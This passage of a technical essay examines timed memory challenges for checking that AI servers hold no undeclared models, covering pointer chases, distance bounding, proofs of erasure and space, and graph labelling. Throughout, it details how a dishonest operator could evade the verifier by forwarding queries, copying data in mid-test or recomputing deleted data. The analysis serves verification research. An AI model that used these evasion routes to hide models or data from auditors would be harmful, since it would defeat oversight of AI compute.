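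A prover could also cheat when the verifier first measures how fast an honest server replies. Adding a few microseconds to its replies during that measurement would make its deadline permanently later. On a B200, it could gain about 0.2 µs without new hardware by running the answering program on both dies and having the one nearer the block read it.

The pointer chase is just as vulnerable, because it multiplies any error in the declared memory speed by the number of reads. If the prover's DRAM takes 85 ns per read instead of the declared 100 ns, a chain of 100,000 reads takes 8.5 milliseconds instead of 10. The prover can use the remaining 1.5 milliseconds to fetch 1% of the blocks from elsewhere.

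The safest defence is for the verifier to base the deadline on the fastest equipment a prover could plausibly have, but an honest operator with ordinary equipment may then fail. Otherwise the verifier has to inspect or supply the network card and memory, and measure how long an honest response takes on a copy of the server that the prover doesn't control.

### Delay and bandwidth

So far each question has asked for one small block at a time, which tests delay. A verifier can also demand a hash of a large amount of data, say 100 gigabytes, which forces the machine to read all of it. This tests bandwidth, the amount of data that a link carries per second. Reading S bytes over a link with delay L and bandwidth B takes about

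T = L + S/B.

The two quantities are separate because a machine can have many requests in flight at once. At 353 ns per read, an H100 has to keep about 1.2 megabytes of requests in flight to use the full 3,350 gigabytes per second of its HBM. A pointer chase has only one request in flight, so it uses only a small fraction of that bandwidth.

*Understanding NVIDIA Grace–Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks* (Graddon, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2026) reports a measured speed of 3,963 gigabytes per second from a Blackwell GPU's own HBM. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* gives nominal speeds of 900 gigabytes per second for NVLink and 50 for one InfiniBand card. The table shows how much longer the data itself takes to arrive over each link than from local HBM.

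| Data requested | Extra transfer time, InfiniBand | Extra transfer time, NVLink |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.08 µs | 0.003 µs |
| 1 MB | 20 µs | 0.9 µs |
| 1 GB | 20 ms | 0.9 ms |
| 100 GB | 2 s | 86 ms |

InfiniBand and NVLink each also add a fixed delay of one to two microseconds, which makes up nearly all of the gap for small requests. Transfer time exceeds this delay above about 75 kilobytes over InfiniBand and 1.5 megabytes over NVLink. The fixed delay is larger with the software in *Demystifying NVSHMEM*, where reading 512 bytes from another server took 17.9 µs and reading 64 kilobytes took 19.7 µs.

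A gap of 2 seconds is easy to measure from anywhere in the building, so the bandwidth test suits a verifier with a distant or noisy instrument. But the machine has to hash the data as it reads, and hashing may be slower than the link. If a GPU hashes 500 gigabytes per second, NVLink can deliver data faster than the GPU can hash it, so scanning remote data takes no longer than scanning local data.

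The bandwidth test is also bad at detecting when a small share of the data is stored outside HBM. Graddon and colleagues measured 304 gigabytes per second when the GPU read the server's ordinary memory, so a scan of 100 gigabytes would take 329 milliseconds from there and 25 from HBM. But a GPU can read from both at once. If the two speeds simply add up, it can read 7 gigabytes from ordinary memory in the 23 milliseconds it needs to read 93 gigabytes from HBM. The prover could then keep 7% of the data outside HBM and finish no later than an honest machine. With 64 random questions, the verifier would have a 99% chance of asking for at least one block stored outside HBM, and it would catch the prover if its instrument could detect the extra delay.

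A less careful prover, one that let Nvidia's software move data between HBM and ordinary memory automatically, would be easier to catch. When Graddon and colleagues tested this software with a program that needed 125% of the GPU's memory, the speed fell from above 4,600 gigabytes per second to 968 or 1,214, depending on how they had prepared the data.

The verifier also has to know how fast an honest scan can run, which depends on the program doing the scan. On an H100, Manjunath and Ramachandra found that bandwidth fell by 35%, from about 3,050 to 1,980 gigabytes per second, when each thread issued eight reads at a time instead of two. If the verifier based its deadline on the slower program, a prover running the faster one would have about a third of the allowed time to spare.

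Newer links are shrinking the bandwidth gap much faster than the gap in delay. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives 30 µs for moving a megabyte over NVLink, but at today's nominal speed the same transfer takes just over 1 µs. A prover can also add more links. Each server in *Demystifying NVSHMEM* has eight InfiniBand cards, which together provide 400 gigabytes per second. Delay has sometimes increased. *Evaluating Modern GPU Interconnect* measured a longer delay on the second version of NVLink than on the first, and Fan and colleagues found that HBM reads took more clock cycles on Blackwell than on Hopper.

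Storage is also narrowing its speed gap with DRAM. Several SSDs working in parallel can deliver data many times faster than one, although each read takes as long as before. A drive like the P5800X narrows the gap in delay too, since its 3 µs reads take only a microsecond or two longer than reads from another server's DRAM. A verifier timing responses through a few network switches could easily mistake one for the other.

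## Can the prover fetch the answer from another machine?

A server that doesn't hold the requested data can use another machine that does. With outsourced storage, the server fetches each block it needs over the network and computes the answer itself. With outsourced computation, it forwards the question to the other machine and returns that machine's answer. For a question about a single block, both methods need one round trip, which takes 1 to 2 µs between neighbouring servers over RDMA. For a question about many blocks, fetching can take one round trip per block, while forwarding still takes only one.

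### Bounding the distance to whoever answers

Access cards have a similar problem. A door meant to open only for a nearby card must check that the card is nearby. Otherwise, a thief at the door can relay the door's messages by radio to the owner's card across town and send back the card's genuine replies, without breaking any cryptography.

*Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Brands and Chaum, 1994) proposed a defence based on timing. The prover picks a string of random bits and commits to it. The verifier then sends one random bit, and the prover immediately combines it with the next bit of its string and returns the result. They repeat this many times, as fast as the connection allows, and the verifier times every round. At the end, the prover reveals its string and signs a record of the exchange. A relay that waits for the distant card answers late. One that guesses has a 50% chance of being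 right in each round, so it passes 20 rounds less than once in a million attempts.

No signal travels faster than light, so the time of a round limits how far away the responder can be. In ordinary fibre a signal takes 5 ns per metre, and it has to go both ways:

distance = slack / (2 × 5 ns per metre),

where the slack is the time the deadline allows beyond what an honest reply needs. With 1 µs of slack, the signal can cover 200 metres of fibre, so a helper can be up to 100 metres away. A circle of that radius covers about three hectares, which could take in a whole data hall.

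The verifier would have to cut the slack below 20 ns to rule out a helper two metres away. On most servers, jitter alone is larger than that. Hancke and Kuhn note in *An RFID distance bounding protocol* that distance bounds of a few metres or less need special physical arrangements for exchanging single bits rapidly. An ordinary network sends packets with headers and checksums, which take longer and vary more in timing.

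Between neighbouring servers, the verifier therefore relies mostly on the delay from the network cards. A prover can reduce that delay, unlike the delay set by the speed of light.

Distance bounding is also fast partly because the two sides prepare the bits beforehand and compute almost nothing in the timed rounds. In a memory test, though, if the prover could prepare a few hundred response bits in advance, the nearby server would need to hold only those bits when the clock started, and the data could be stored anywhere. The verifier therefore has to wait until the timed round to reveal which position the prover must look up. Bursuc and colleagues use timed rounds like this in their protocols for erasing memory.

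The prover also owns both machines, which makes the problem harder. Stajano, Wong and Christianson describe a "terrorist fraud", in which a sympathetic citizen helps a terrorist get past an immigration officer at a border by supplying the correct answers. A person might hesitate to lend out their identity like this, but a data-centre operator can copy any key or file to any of its servers. A timed reply can show that something nearby had the answer, but if two servers are both close enough, it can't show which one.

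### Making each read wait for the one before

A verifier that can't reliably detect one extra round trip can try to force many of them. Suppose it asks for a hash of 333 randomly chosen blocks. If it sends all the positions at once, a prover without the data can request all the blocks together. At 32 bytes each, they come to about 11 kilobytes, which a link carrying 50 gigabytes per second delivers in 0.2 µs. Fetching the whole batch therefore takes the prover about 1.7 µs, hardly longer than fetching a single block.

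A pointer chase prevents this overlap. The verifier sends one starting position and a fresh random number, and the server hashes that number with each block to find the next one. If every read has to cross the network, which takes 1.5 µs, 333 reads add 500 µs. The same chain takes about 33 µs in local DRAM, so a verifier could detect the difference even over a connection with 50 µs of jitter.

Cloud-storage researchers have used the opposite arrangement, in which the reads can overlap. *How to tell if your cloud files are vulnerable to drive crashes* (Bowers, Van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) describes a way for customers to check that a provider has spread a file over several hard drives, so that the file would survive if some of them failed. The method, called Remote Assessment of Fault Tolerance (RAFT), uses an erasure code to make lost blocks recoverable. The customer asks for a collection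 of blocks and times the response. Several drives can read at once, so the response comes faster when the file is on more drives.

If a disk needs 8 milliseconds for each random read, it would deliver 100 blocks in 800 milliseconds, while five such disks sharing the work would need 160. A customer could notice that difference over the internet. Bowers and colleagues found in experiments that such tests can work.

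However, RAFT depends on the storage being slow. An SSD that takes 0.1 milliseconds per read could return the 100 blocks one after another in 10 milliseconds, so a provider could put the whole file on one SSD and answer faster than an honest provider with five disks.

### When the other machine runs the chain

The pointer chase stops working if the other machine holds all the data, because the challenged server can forward the starting position and random number, then wait for the result. Forwarding adds 1.5 µs whether the chain has 333 reads or 333 million.

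A prover can also combine fetching and forwarding. Suppose it splits the data between two servers that both run the answering program. Whenever the next block is on the other server, the server working on the chain passes the unfinished chain over instead of fetching the block. If one of the servers holds a fraction f of the data, a chain of n reads changes servers about 2f(1 − f)n times, and each change takes half a round trip. The following delays are for 333 reads and a round trip of 1.5 µs.

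| Share of data on the other server | Extra time when fetching every missing block | Extra time when handing over the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 µs | 5 µs |
| 50% | 250 µs | 125 µs |
| 99% | 495 µs | 6 µs |
| 100% | 500 µs | 1.5 µs |

A verifier can easily catch a prover that keeps half its data elsewhere, but would struggle to catch one that keeps all of it elsewhere. Making the chain 100 times longer would bring the extra time in the 1% and 99% cases to about 500 µs, even for a prover that hands over the chain, but it would not help with the last row.

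A longer chain of reads may even help a prover that forwards it to a machine with faster memory. If each read takes 90 ns on that machine instead of 100 ns, the time saved makes up for the round trip after 150 reads.

### PoSME, a chain limited by memory delay

*PoSME* (Condrey, 2026) describes a much longer chain of dependent reads. PoSME, short for Proof of Sequential Memory Execution, is meant to show that someone carried out a long computation that can't be split up and run in parallel. Condrey suggests uses such as supporting a claim of authorship, but doesn't propose it for checking AI hardware.

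The computation runs on a one-gigabyte table of about 16.8 million blocks. In each step the processor reads eight blocks, using the contents of each to find the next. It then overwrites another block with a hash of that block's old contents and what it has just read. The table keeps changing, so the prover can't read ahead. Condrey recommends 67 million steps, or four for every block in the table.

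The verifier doesn't have to repeat all this. The prover uses Merkle roots to commit to the state of the table after every step. A hash of those commitments then selects 128 steps for the prover to open, so it can't choose which ones to show. Condrey estimates that checking them takes about 6 milliseconds on a desktop computer.

Condrey ran PoSME on 17 CPU platforms and found that hashing took at most about 3% of the time. He attributes almost all the rest to waiting for DRAM. GPUs were much slower than CPUs because a chain allows only one read at a time. An Nvidia H100 took 82 µs per step, against 5.9 µs for the CPU in the same machine, and the other GPUs he tested were 17 to 19 times slower than their CPUs.

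A full run takes two to three minutes. If the table were on another server and the processor had to fetch each block over the network, the 537 million reads would add about 13 minutes. Forwarding the whole job to that server would add only 1.5 µs, which is too little for any verifier to detect in a run that long.

The fastest platform in the benchmarks, an Apple M-series computer, took 1,783 ns per step, while the slowest cloud server took 4,047 ns. If the verifier set its deadline for the cloud server, the prover could forward the job to the Apple machine and finish in less than half the time. Condrey calculates that the memory accesses in a step should take 450 ns, a quarter of the Apple machine's time. If a better program could cut some of the rest, the prover would have even more time to spare.

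PoSME proves that someone performed the steps, but Condrey doesn't claim that it measures time. He estimates that a special-purpose chip with HBM could perform the steps 1.3 times faster. In *Proof of Sequential Memory Execution (PoSME)*, a draft specification for the internet standards community, Condrey (2026) puts HBM's advantage at 1.6 to 2 times and tells users who need proof of elapsed time to add an external clock.

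Condrey's draft does go further in another respect, because its intended use is to prove that the steps took place on "a single computing device". But the verification procedure cannot check this, because its inputs (the seed, the parameters, the final hash, the commitments and the opened steps) would be the same if two machines had shared the work or if the computation had taken place in another country.

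PoSME could at most supply the chain of reads for a memory challenge. The verifier would still need its own clock and some other way to stop the prover from forwarding the job. In the draft, the prover times each step with its processor's own counter and includes the result in the running hash, so that a verifier can look for the small irregularities of real DRAM. But as Condrey acknowledges, a prover can forge timings that it reports itself. The draft's verification procedure also leaves the timing out when it recomputes the hash.

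### Copying the data in after the first question

A prover can start copying all the data from the other machine when the first question arrives. Eight InfiniBand cards with a combined speed of 400 gigabytes per second can move a 140-gigabyte model in 0.35 seconds, provided the server can clear enough space. After that, the server holds the data and answers from its own memory.

This defeats a distant verifier that relies on averaging. With 50 µs of jitter, the verifier might spend 28 seconds asking 28,000 questions. Only the first 350 could require a remote read, so the mean response time would rise by less than 0.02 µs. That is far below the 0.3 µs of noise that remains after averaging. A verifier that could judge each reply separately would catch the prover on the first question.

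If the prover knows when the test will take place, it can copy the data beforehand and always answer on time. The verifier therefore has to keep both the time of the test and the positions secret. Cankaya regards this early copying as the main evasion left once a probe can detect remote reads. He proposes filling the server's entire capacity, so that the prover can't move the claimed data in without moving everything else out.

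### Closing off the other machine

The most direct defense against forwarding is a clock close enough to the server to detect a single round trip to another machine. Cankaya cites a benchmark in which response times over PCIe stayed within 80 ns of each other 99.9% of the time, while an RDMA round trip takes at least 1 µs. With timing this precise, short questions work best, because a faster machine answering a one-block question has almost no chance to make up the time lost on the trip. Long chains are then useful mainly for finding small amounts of missing data.

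The cost depends on how finely the verifier needs to tell memories apart. If it only has to separate broad groups, Cankaya thinks a small change to the network taps may be enough. At the finest resolution, the verifier would need an expensive system with a probe for every server. He expects one probe for each group of GPUs connected by NVLink to cost far less than the hardware it monitors. However, GPUs in the same group could still fetch answers from one another unless the probe could also detect a read over NVLink.

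To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet demonstrated a network probe that can tell one server's DRAM from another's. Such a probe would need precise timing, a protocol that works with many kinds of server, random numbers the prover can't predict, and a channel for reporting to the verifier.

A verifier can avoid this measurement problem by physically disconnecting the RDMA links. If the server has no fast connection to another machine, a deadline of several milliseconds may be enough, and the verifier no longer needs to detect a difference of 1 µs. The verifier would also have to deal with NVLink, which is harder to disconnect where it runs through a circuit board or the back of a rack. The link that carries the questions must lead only to the verifier's device. While the cables are disconnected, the server can't take part in any job that depends on them.

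Some deadline is still necessary, because a server might communicate by radio or through its power supply. Cankaya thinks keeping such hidden channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, a 32-byte answer takes about a quarter of a second to arrive, so it would miss a 10-millisecond deadline.

The verifier can also leave the machines connected and draw a perimeter around all those that could help one another. It then tests what the group stores as a whole, without identifying which machine stores what. This is usually all it needs to know to check a rule against undeclared models. If the verifier fills the memory of every machine in the group and tests them together, none has room to store another's share. In Cankaya's design, a perimeter could contain a few hundred chips for AI systems that answer users' requests, but might have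 to contain the entire cluster for training.

If the prover forwarded a question to a machine outside the perimeter, the network taps would record hashes of the question and its answer, which the prover would have to explain later. The verifier could also install a device that held every packet at the boundary for a millisecond during the test, making an outside round trip hundreds of times slower than one between neighbouring servers. But these defences work only on cables the verifier knows about. With a 10-millisecond deadline, a machine connected by an undeclared fibre could answer in time from up to 1,000 kilometres away.

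## Can the prover recompute the answer instead of storing it?

A server that can't reach another machine in time may still be able to recompute the data it has deleted. This depends on how the verifier generated the fill, the incompressible data that takes up the memory.

If the fill consists of truly random numbers, no calculation leads back to them, but the verifier has to send every byte. At the 50 gigabytes per second of one InfiniBand card, filling 1,000 gigabytes of memory takes 20 seconds. Another 100 terabytes of SSDs would take at least 33 minutes, and the verifier would need an equally fast link to every server it tests. (It can at least avoid storing a copy, by generating the numbers from a seed that it keeps secret.)

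Sending the seed to the prover avoids the transfer, but the prover can then keep the seed and throw away the data. The simplest way to expand a seed is to number the blocks and hash each number together with the seed:

block i = H(seed, i).

This lets the verifier check any block with one hash, but the prover can also produce any block that way. The hash function SHA-256 processes a short input in 64 rounds. A circuit that does one round per cycle at 2 GHz would finish in 32 ns, while a read from DRAM takes about 100 ns. A cheater with such a circuit could store 32 bytes instead of 1,000 gigabytes and answer faster than an honest server.

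The verifier could instead link the blocks in a chain, making each block the hash of the one before. A prover that kept only the seed would then need billions of hashes to compute a block near the end. But a prover that kept every sixteenth block could rebuild any other with at most 15 hashes, using a sixteenth of the memory. The verifier needs a fill in which many blocks become slow to rebuild, whichever ones the prover drops.

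### Proofs of secure erasure

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) described the first protocol of this kind, which lets a verifier clear malware from a small sensor. The verifier sends as many random bits as the sensor can store, and the sensor overwrites all its writable memory with them and sends them back. The program that does this sits in a small read-only memory, which the malware can't alter.

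The sensor could return a short hash of the random bits instead of sending them all back. But an infected sensor could hash the bits as they arrived and never store them. Perito and Tsudik therefore use a keyed hash and make the last bits of the transmission the key. The sensor can't start hashing until it has the key, so it must store all the bits that come before the key.

The data that fills the memory can also be useful. In another version of the protocol, the verifier encrypts the sensor's new software and sends it in place of random bits. The encrypted software looks random to the sensor. After the sensor passes the test, the verifier sends the decryption key. An AI server could receive its next model weights this way, although somebody other than the prover would have to encrypt them and hold the key.

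Sending the fill was slow, taking about 59 seconds to transmit 644 kilobytes to one of the sensors. Perito and Tsudik left sending less data to future work, and pointed out that an earlier scheme, which filled memory from a seed, let a dishonest device trade computation for memory. They also assumed that the device had no outside help and kept "complete radio silence" during the test. They suggested that a verifier might enforce this by jamming the device's radio.

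Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs (2010), in *One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions*, showed how to use a seed by constructing hash functions that have a short description but need a lot of memory to compute. A device with a certain amount of storage can't compute such a function, but one with slightly more can. The verifier sends the short description, and the device can produce the right output only by using the memory that the verifier wants to clear.

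According to Gil-Pons and colleagues, this protocol's computing time grows with the square of the memory size. That may be acceptable for a small sensor, but 1,000 gigabytes contain about 31 billion 32-byte blocks, and the square of that is about 10²¹. At a billion hashes per second, that many hashes would take 31,000 years. A later protocol by Karvelas and Kiayias is much faster, but its security proof covers only 1/32 of the memory.

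### Proofs of space

An erasure proof only has to show that a device used its memory once. In *Proofs of Space*, Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues wanted to show that someone keeps storage set aside over time. In their example, a free email service asks each new user to dedicate 100 gigabytes of disk space, so that a spammer would need too much disk space to register thousands of addresses. The user's computer calculates a large file from a short message and sends the service the file's Merkle root. From time to time, the service asks for a few random entries from the file.

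In any protocol where the prover generates the file from a short message, it can delete the file, keep the message and rebuild the file before the next test. *Proofs of Space* therefore guarantees only that a cheater must either keep a fixed share of the storage or spend time proportional to the size of the whole file on every test. A verifier can rule out rebuilding by setting a short enough deadline.

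A Merkle root doesn't show that the user calculated the file correctly, so the service checks a random sample of entries against the entries they depend on. This check can miss a small share of wrong entries, which a cheater could set to zero and avoid storing. The email service can tolerate that, but a verifier would have to count the saved storage as space where something could be hidden.

### Labelling a graph

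Both of these seed-based methods calculate their data by labelling a graph. The graph is a set of numbered points, or nodes, joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. If an arrow runs from node 3 to node 4, node 3 is a parent of node 4. Each node gets a label, which is the hash of its own number and the labels of its parents:

ℓ(v) = H(v, ℓ(p₁), ℓ(p₂), …).

The verifier's seed determines which hash function the prover has to use, so labels from an earlier test are useless. A small graph of eight nodes might have these labels:

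- ℓ1 = H(1)
- ℓ2 = H(2, ℓ1)
- ℓ3 = H(3, ℓ2, ℓ1)
- ℓ4 = H(4, ℓ3, ℓ1)
- ℓ5 = H(5, ℓ4, ℓ2)
- ℓ6 = H(6, ℓ5, ℓ3)
- ℓ7 = H(7, ℓ6, ℓ2)
- ℓ8 = H(8, ℓ7, ℓ4)

An honest prover calculates all eight and keeps them. A cheater deletes some and hopes to restore them when the verifier asks.

| Labels deleted | Label requested | Labels to calculate, in order | Hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 5, 6, 7 | 7 | 5, 6, 7 | 3 |
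| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 8 | 4, 8 | 2 |
| all | 8 | 1 to 8 | 8 |

A cheater that deletes the four even-numbered labels saves half its memory and can still answer any question with at most two hashes. Adding more arrows to the graph wouldn't prevent this, because a prover that is supposed to store every label can delete one and recompute it from its parents with a single hash.

The honest prover therefore has to calculate some labels that it doesn't keep. Suppose it keeps only labels 5 to 8 and overwrites the first four. A cheater that then deletes label 7 has to calculate labels 1, 2 and 7 to get it back, which takes three hashes. Label 6 would take four, and labels 5 and 8 would take five each.

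But nobody can force a cheater to keep the same labels as an honest prover. It could keep labels 2, 4 and 6, which is three labels instead of four. It would then already have label 6, and could compute label 5 or 7 with one hash and label 8 with two. This frees a quarter of the memory for very little extra computation, so this graph is too weak for a memory challenge.

### Pebbling and depth-robustness

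Cryptographers analyse these choices with a pebbling game, in which a pebble on a node means the prover has that node's label in memory. A cheating prover starts by placing a limited number of pebbles on any nodes it likes, and the verifier then names a node. The prover can remove pebbles at any time, but it can add one only to a node whose parents all have pebbles. Adding a pebble represents calculating a hash. The graph is suitable if, wherever the prover places its first pebbles, many nodes still take a long time to reach.

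In the example above, the cheater starts with pebbles on nodes 2, 4 and 6. When the verifier names node 8, the cheater places a pebble on 7 and then on 8.

The game leaves out some of what a real cheater could do, because memory doesn't have to contain whole labels. *Proofs of Space* gives the example of a prover that stores the XOR of two labels in a single block. Given that block and either label, the prover can recover the other, so it can compute whichever label takes less work and get the second without hashing. The paper's security proof assumes that tricks like this don't give a cheater much of an advantage.

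A good graph needs to be depth-robust. Bursuc and colleagues define this property for a graph in which an honest prover stores m labels. The graph is (m, γ)-depth-robust if, for any set of s < m labels that a cheater stores, at least m − s of the labels the verifier can ask for each lie at the end of a path of γ or more missing labels.

The cheater must compute the labels along such a path one after another, because each hash needs the result of the previous one. If it stores 1% fewer labels than it should, at least 1% of the verifier's questions will each take it γ or more hashes to answer. Earlier definitions required only one long path to remain. That is too weak when the verifier asks for a single random label in each round, because it would almost never ask for the one slow label.

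### Erasing memory when the prover has a helper

Bursuc and colleagues use such a graph in a protocol with three phases. First, the prover receives the seed, calculates the labels and fills its memory with m of them, each w bits long. The verifier then asks for one random label in each of r timed rounds, and the prover only has to look it up. Finally, the verifier checks the returned labels and the response times.

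The prover's calculation must not need much more memory than the labels it stores at the end. If it needed twice as much, half the memory would be free once the calculation finished, and the prover could hide something there. The graph must therefore allow what Bursuc and colleagues call in-place labelling, in which the prover writes new labels over old ones and needs only a small, constant amount of extra space.

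The graph is built by repeatedly joining two copies of a smaller one. Butterfly graphs connect the copies. These are networks that offer separate paths between inputs and outputs, and a prover can also label them in place. The labelling program must stay in memory, and it took up 3.4 kilobytes in the prototype.

Earlier proofs assumed an isolated prover. Bursuc and colleagues instead use distance bounding, which only requires any helper to be too far away to respond within a round. In their security model, the cheater has a distant part and a local part. The distant part has unlimited memory and computing power, knows the whole fill, and can rewrite the device's memory before every round, but it can't do anything between a question and its answer. The local part must answer from at most M bits of memory, using at most q hashes.

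The helper has no access to the next question in advance, so its knowledge is limited to what it can fit into those M bits for the device. The proof shows that if M bits let the device answer many more questions than M/w labels would, someone could use the device to compress random data, which is impossible. Changing the memory between rounds doesn't help either, because every question is random and independent of the last.

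An earlier protocol with timed rounds, by one of the same researchers, was weaker on this point. Each question depended on the earlier ones, and the prover could discard any part of the stored structure that later questions could no longer reach.

If q is less than γ, the chance that the cheater passes all r rounds is at most

(M′/m)^r + 2^(−w₀).

M′ is roughly the number of labels that fit in the cheater's memory, and the second term is usually small enough to ignore. For a device with 100 kilobytes of memory and 32-byte labels, Bursuc and colleagues calculate that 112 rounds are enough to limit a cheater hiding 6 kilobytes of malware to a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing.

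The result assumes that the hash function behaves like a random function and that the verifier knows how much memory the device has. The verifier also needs an independent way to identify the device, such as looking at it. Finally, the result assumes that any helper is distant, so in a data centre it does not cover help from a server that could reply before the deadline.

Nor does the theorem stop the helper from keeping a copy of the erased data and sending it back a minute after the test.

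### How much memory the proof covers

The 112-round figure applies to a "graph-restricted" attacker, Bursuc and colleagues' term for one that may compress, cut up or combine labels in any way but never guesses. Every hash it calculates is a real label in the graph, and every answer it gives is correct. For this attacker, M′ is M/w, rounded up.

For an attacker without these restrictions, the proof has to use a smaller effective label size,

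w₀ = w − log₂ m − log₂ q,

and M′ becomes M/w₀. The proof then allows for the possibility that the attacker's memory holds more labels than would normally fit. In the example with 6 kilobytes of malware, an attacker that can make 15 hashes per round has an M′ slightly larger than m. The bound comes out above 1, so it doesn't rule out anything, however many rounds the verifier runs.

The gap is wider on a large server. With 1,000 gigabytes of memory and 32-byte labels, log₂ m is about 35. If q is again 15, the effective label size falls from 256 bits to 217, and the proof doesn't cover an unrestricted attacker that keeps back less than about 151 gigabytes. That is enough space for a model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up 140 gigabytes.

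This is a gap in the proof, and Bursuc and colleagues don't describe an attack that exploits it. They leave closing it to future work. If the verifier sends random data instead of a seed, the gap shrinks to only about one bit per block, or 3.9 gigabytes on the same server. Their theorem for that protocol holds however fast the cheater can compute.

In principle, labels of 4 kilobytes would shrink the gap for the graph-based protocol to about 1 gigabyte. But common hash functions produce long outputs by stretching a short internal state. A prover could store that state, which takes a few hundred bytes at most, and stretch it again when the verifier asks. The longer labels would then be easy to compress, and the theorem wouldn't apply to them.

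### How many hashes fit before the deadline

The condition that q is less than γ looks like a mathematical detail, but q depends on the prover's hardware. It is roughly the time left over for cheating divided by the time per hash:

q ≈ (deadline − fastest possible reply) / time per hash.

SHA-256 needs two passes of 64 rounds to compute a label with two parents, so the 2 GHz circuit described above would take 64 ns. If honest replies take 2 µs and the deadline is 2.5 µs, as in the earlier example, the cheater has 0.5 µs to spare, enough for seven hashes. If a secretly installed network card saves it another 1 µs, it has time for 23. If the verifier has disconnected the server from its neighbours and relies on a 10-millisecond deadline, the cheater can compute about 156,000 hashes.

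Bursuc and colleagues were considering small devices and short rounds when they judged that a realistic attacker could compute only a few hashes in time. They therefore offer a light version of their protocol with γ = 16, in which the prover computes its labels in separate groups of 16, using 734 hashes per group. This version would defeat a cheater who can compute seven hashes in time, but one who can compute 23 might succeed.

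Larger groups give a larger γ. The figures below come from Bursuc and colleagues' formula for the number of nodes, at 64 ns per hash. The last row is close to their full protocol on a server with 1,000 gigabytes of memory.

| Labels per group (equal to γ) | Least time to restore a missing label | Hashes per stored label during the fill | Hashes for the verifier to check one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
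| 16 | 1 µs | 46 | 734 |
| 1,024 | 66 µs | 226 | 231,000 |
| 262,144 | 17 ms | 690 | 181 million |
| 17 billion | 18 minutes | 2,386 | 41 trillion |

Making the groups larger slows down a cheater far more than it adds to the work of filling the memory. Going from groups of 16 to groups of 262,144 multiplies the time to restore a label by more than 16,000 but multiplies the work of filling the memory by only 15. The verifier could also require a slower hash function, but that would slow the fill by the same factor as the cheater.

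The last column matters because the verifier also has to know the right answer. With separate groups, it can wait until after the timed rounds and recalculate only the group containing the label it requested. At a billion hashes per second, checking an answer from a group of 262,144 labels takes about 0.2 seconds. If a single graph covers the whole memory, the verifier has to repeat all the prover's work.

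With a 10-millisecond deadline, groups of 262,144 would be enough if the prover's fastest circuit took 64 ns per hash. They would fail if it took less than 38 ns, which a circuit that did two rounds per cycle might manage. Groups of about a million would be enough for circuits as fast as 9.5 ns per hash and would need only 23% more hashing during the fill. A verifier that doesn't know what hardware the prover has built can therefore use larger groups to allow for a circuit several times faster than any it knows of.

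Parallel hardware helps the cheater less than its raw speed suggests. A GPU can calculate a huge number of hashes at once, but it can't calculate the second label on a path until it has the first. With γ = 262,144, a thousand GPUs would take as long as one to work through a single path. A chip that calculates each hash quickly helps a cheater most.

But the theorem limits the total number of hashes, including those run in parallel. A GPU could exceed the limit of 262,144 within 10 milliseconds without finishing a single path, and the theorem would then no longer apply as stated. Its proof relies on the order of the hashes along a path, so a version that counted sequential steps would probably hold. In that version, parallel hashes would widen the gap for unrestricted attackers, but slowly, because the effective label size depends on q only logarithmically. Bursuc and colleagues don't discuss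 parallel hardware, and somebody would have to work out that version before a verifier relied on it.

An undeclared accelerator has its own memory, so even if it is too slow to rebuild labels in time, it leaves room for a hidden model, just as an unlisted memory module would.

### When recomputing pays

The cryptocurrency Chia shows what operators do when recomputing data costs less than storing it. Its participants, called farmers, fill drives with large files called plots and earn coins by answering random questions about them.

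A Chia plot consists of tables of function outputs instead of graph labels. *Proofs of Space* explains why the simplest such design is weak. The verifier describes a random-looking shuffle of N numbers, and the prover stores a table showing where each number came from. A well-known shortcut lets a cheater find any entry using about √N stored values and √N steps. For a table of a trillion entries, the cheater would need about a million of each.

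Chia links several tables together to block this shortcut, but developers still released software that leaves out part of each plot and has a GPU rebuild the missing part when a question requires it. Farmers could fit more of these compressed plots on the same drives, but they had to buy GPUs and use more electricity. This worked because a farmer has seconds to answer and each question involves only a small share of its plots, so one GPU could serve many drives.

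Chia's developers responded by designing a new plot format intended to make this kind of compression unprofitable. Making it unprofitable is enough for a cryptocurrency, because farmers give up a trick that costs them more than it earns. A government might accept the loss, so a verifier has to choose a γ large enough that a prover who recomputes the answer misses the deadline however much it spends.

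## What have timed memory checks shown on real devices?

Security researchers first used timed memory checks to find malware. They call the method software attestation, and it is meant to show that a device is running the right code without relying on security hardware. Most of the early work used small devices and ordinary PCs. Two later experiments were run on data-centre GPUs, and one involved timed questions about 60 gigabytes of data in HBM.

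### Timing a checksum

SWATT and Pioneer, two early systems, have the device calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on all the memory it covers. The verifier sends a random starting value, and the device reads its memory in an unpredictable order set by that value, mixing what it finds into the checksum. The verifier knows what the memory should contain, so it can calculate the right answer itself, and it also times the reply.

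Suppose malware has overwritten location 5,000. The checksum will come out wrong unless the malware keeps the original contents somewhere else and redirects any read of location 5,000 to that copy. That read could come at any point, so the malware has to check the address before every read. If each round of the checksum takes 20 instructions and this check adds two, the whole calculation takes about 10% longer. After millions of rounds, the delay is easy to measure.

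Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) point out in *SAGE* that SWATT checks a device's entire memory, which takes too long on a large system. Random reads hit some locations several times before they reach others, so covering n locations takes about n × ln n reads. A server with 1,000 gigabytes of memory holds 125 billion eight-byte words. Covering them would take about 3.2 trillion reads, or 3.7 days at 100 ns per read. A check for malware has to cover everything because malware may need to change only one instruction, but a few hundred random questions can expose a hidden model.

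Pioneer covers much less, because its checksum program checks only its own code. Once the verifier trusts that program, it can use the program to check and start others. The program is tied closely to one processor, the Pentium 4, because the verifier has to know exactly how long an honest run takes. Kovah and colleagues later extended the method to Windows PCs, so that a company could check its computers remotely.

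All these systems assume that nobody can calculate the checksum faster than the verifier's own program. A malware author who found a way to save two instructions per round could use them to check addresses and still finish on time. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) calls SWATT and Pioneer "largely heuristic" because neither has a proven limit on how much extra work an attacker can hide. It adds that an attacker on the device may be able to replay old answers, reorder the calculation or exploit memory with predictable contents, such as a region full of zeros.

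### A checksum on a GPU

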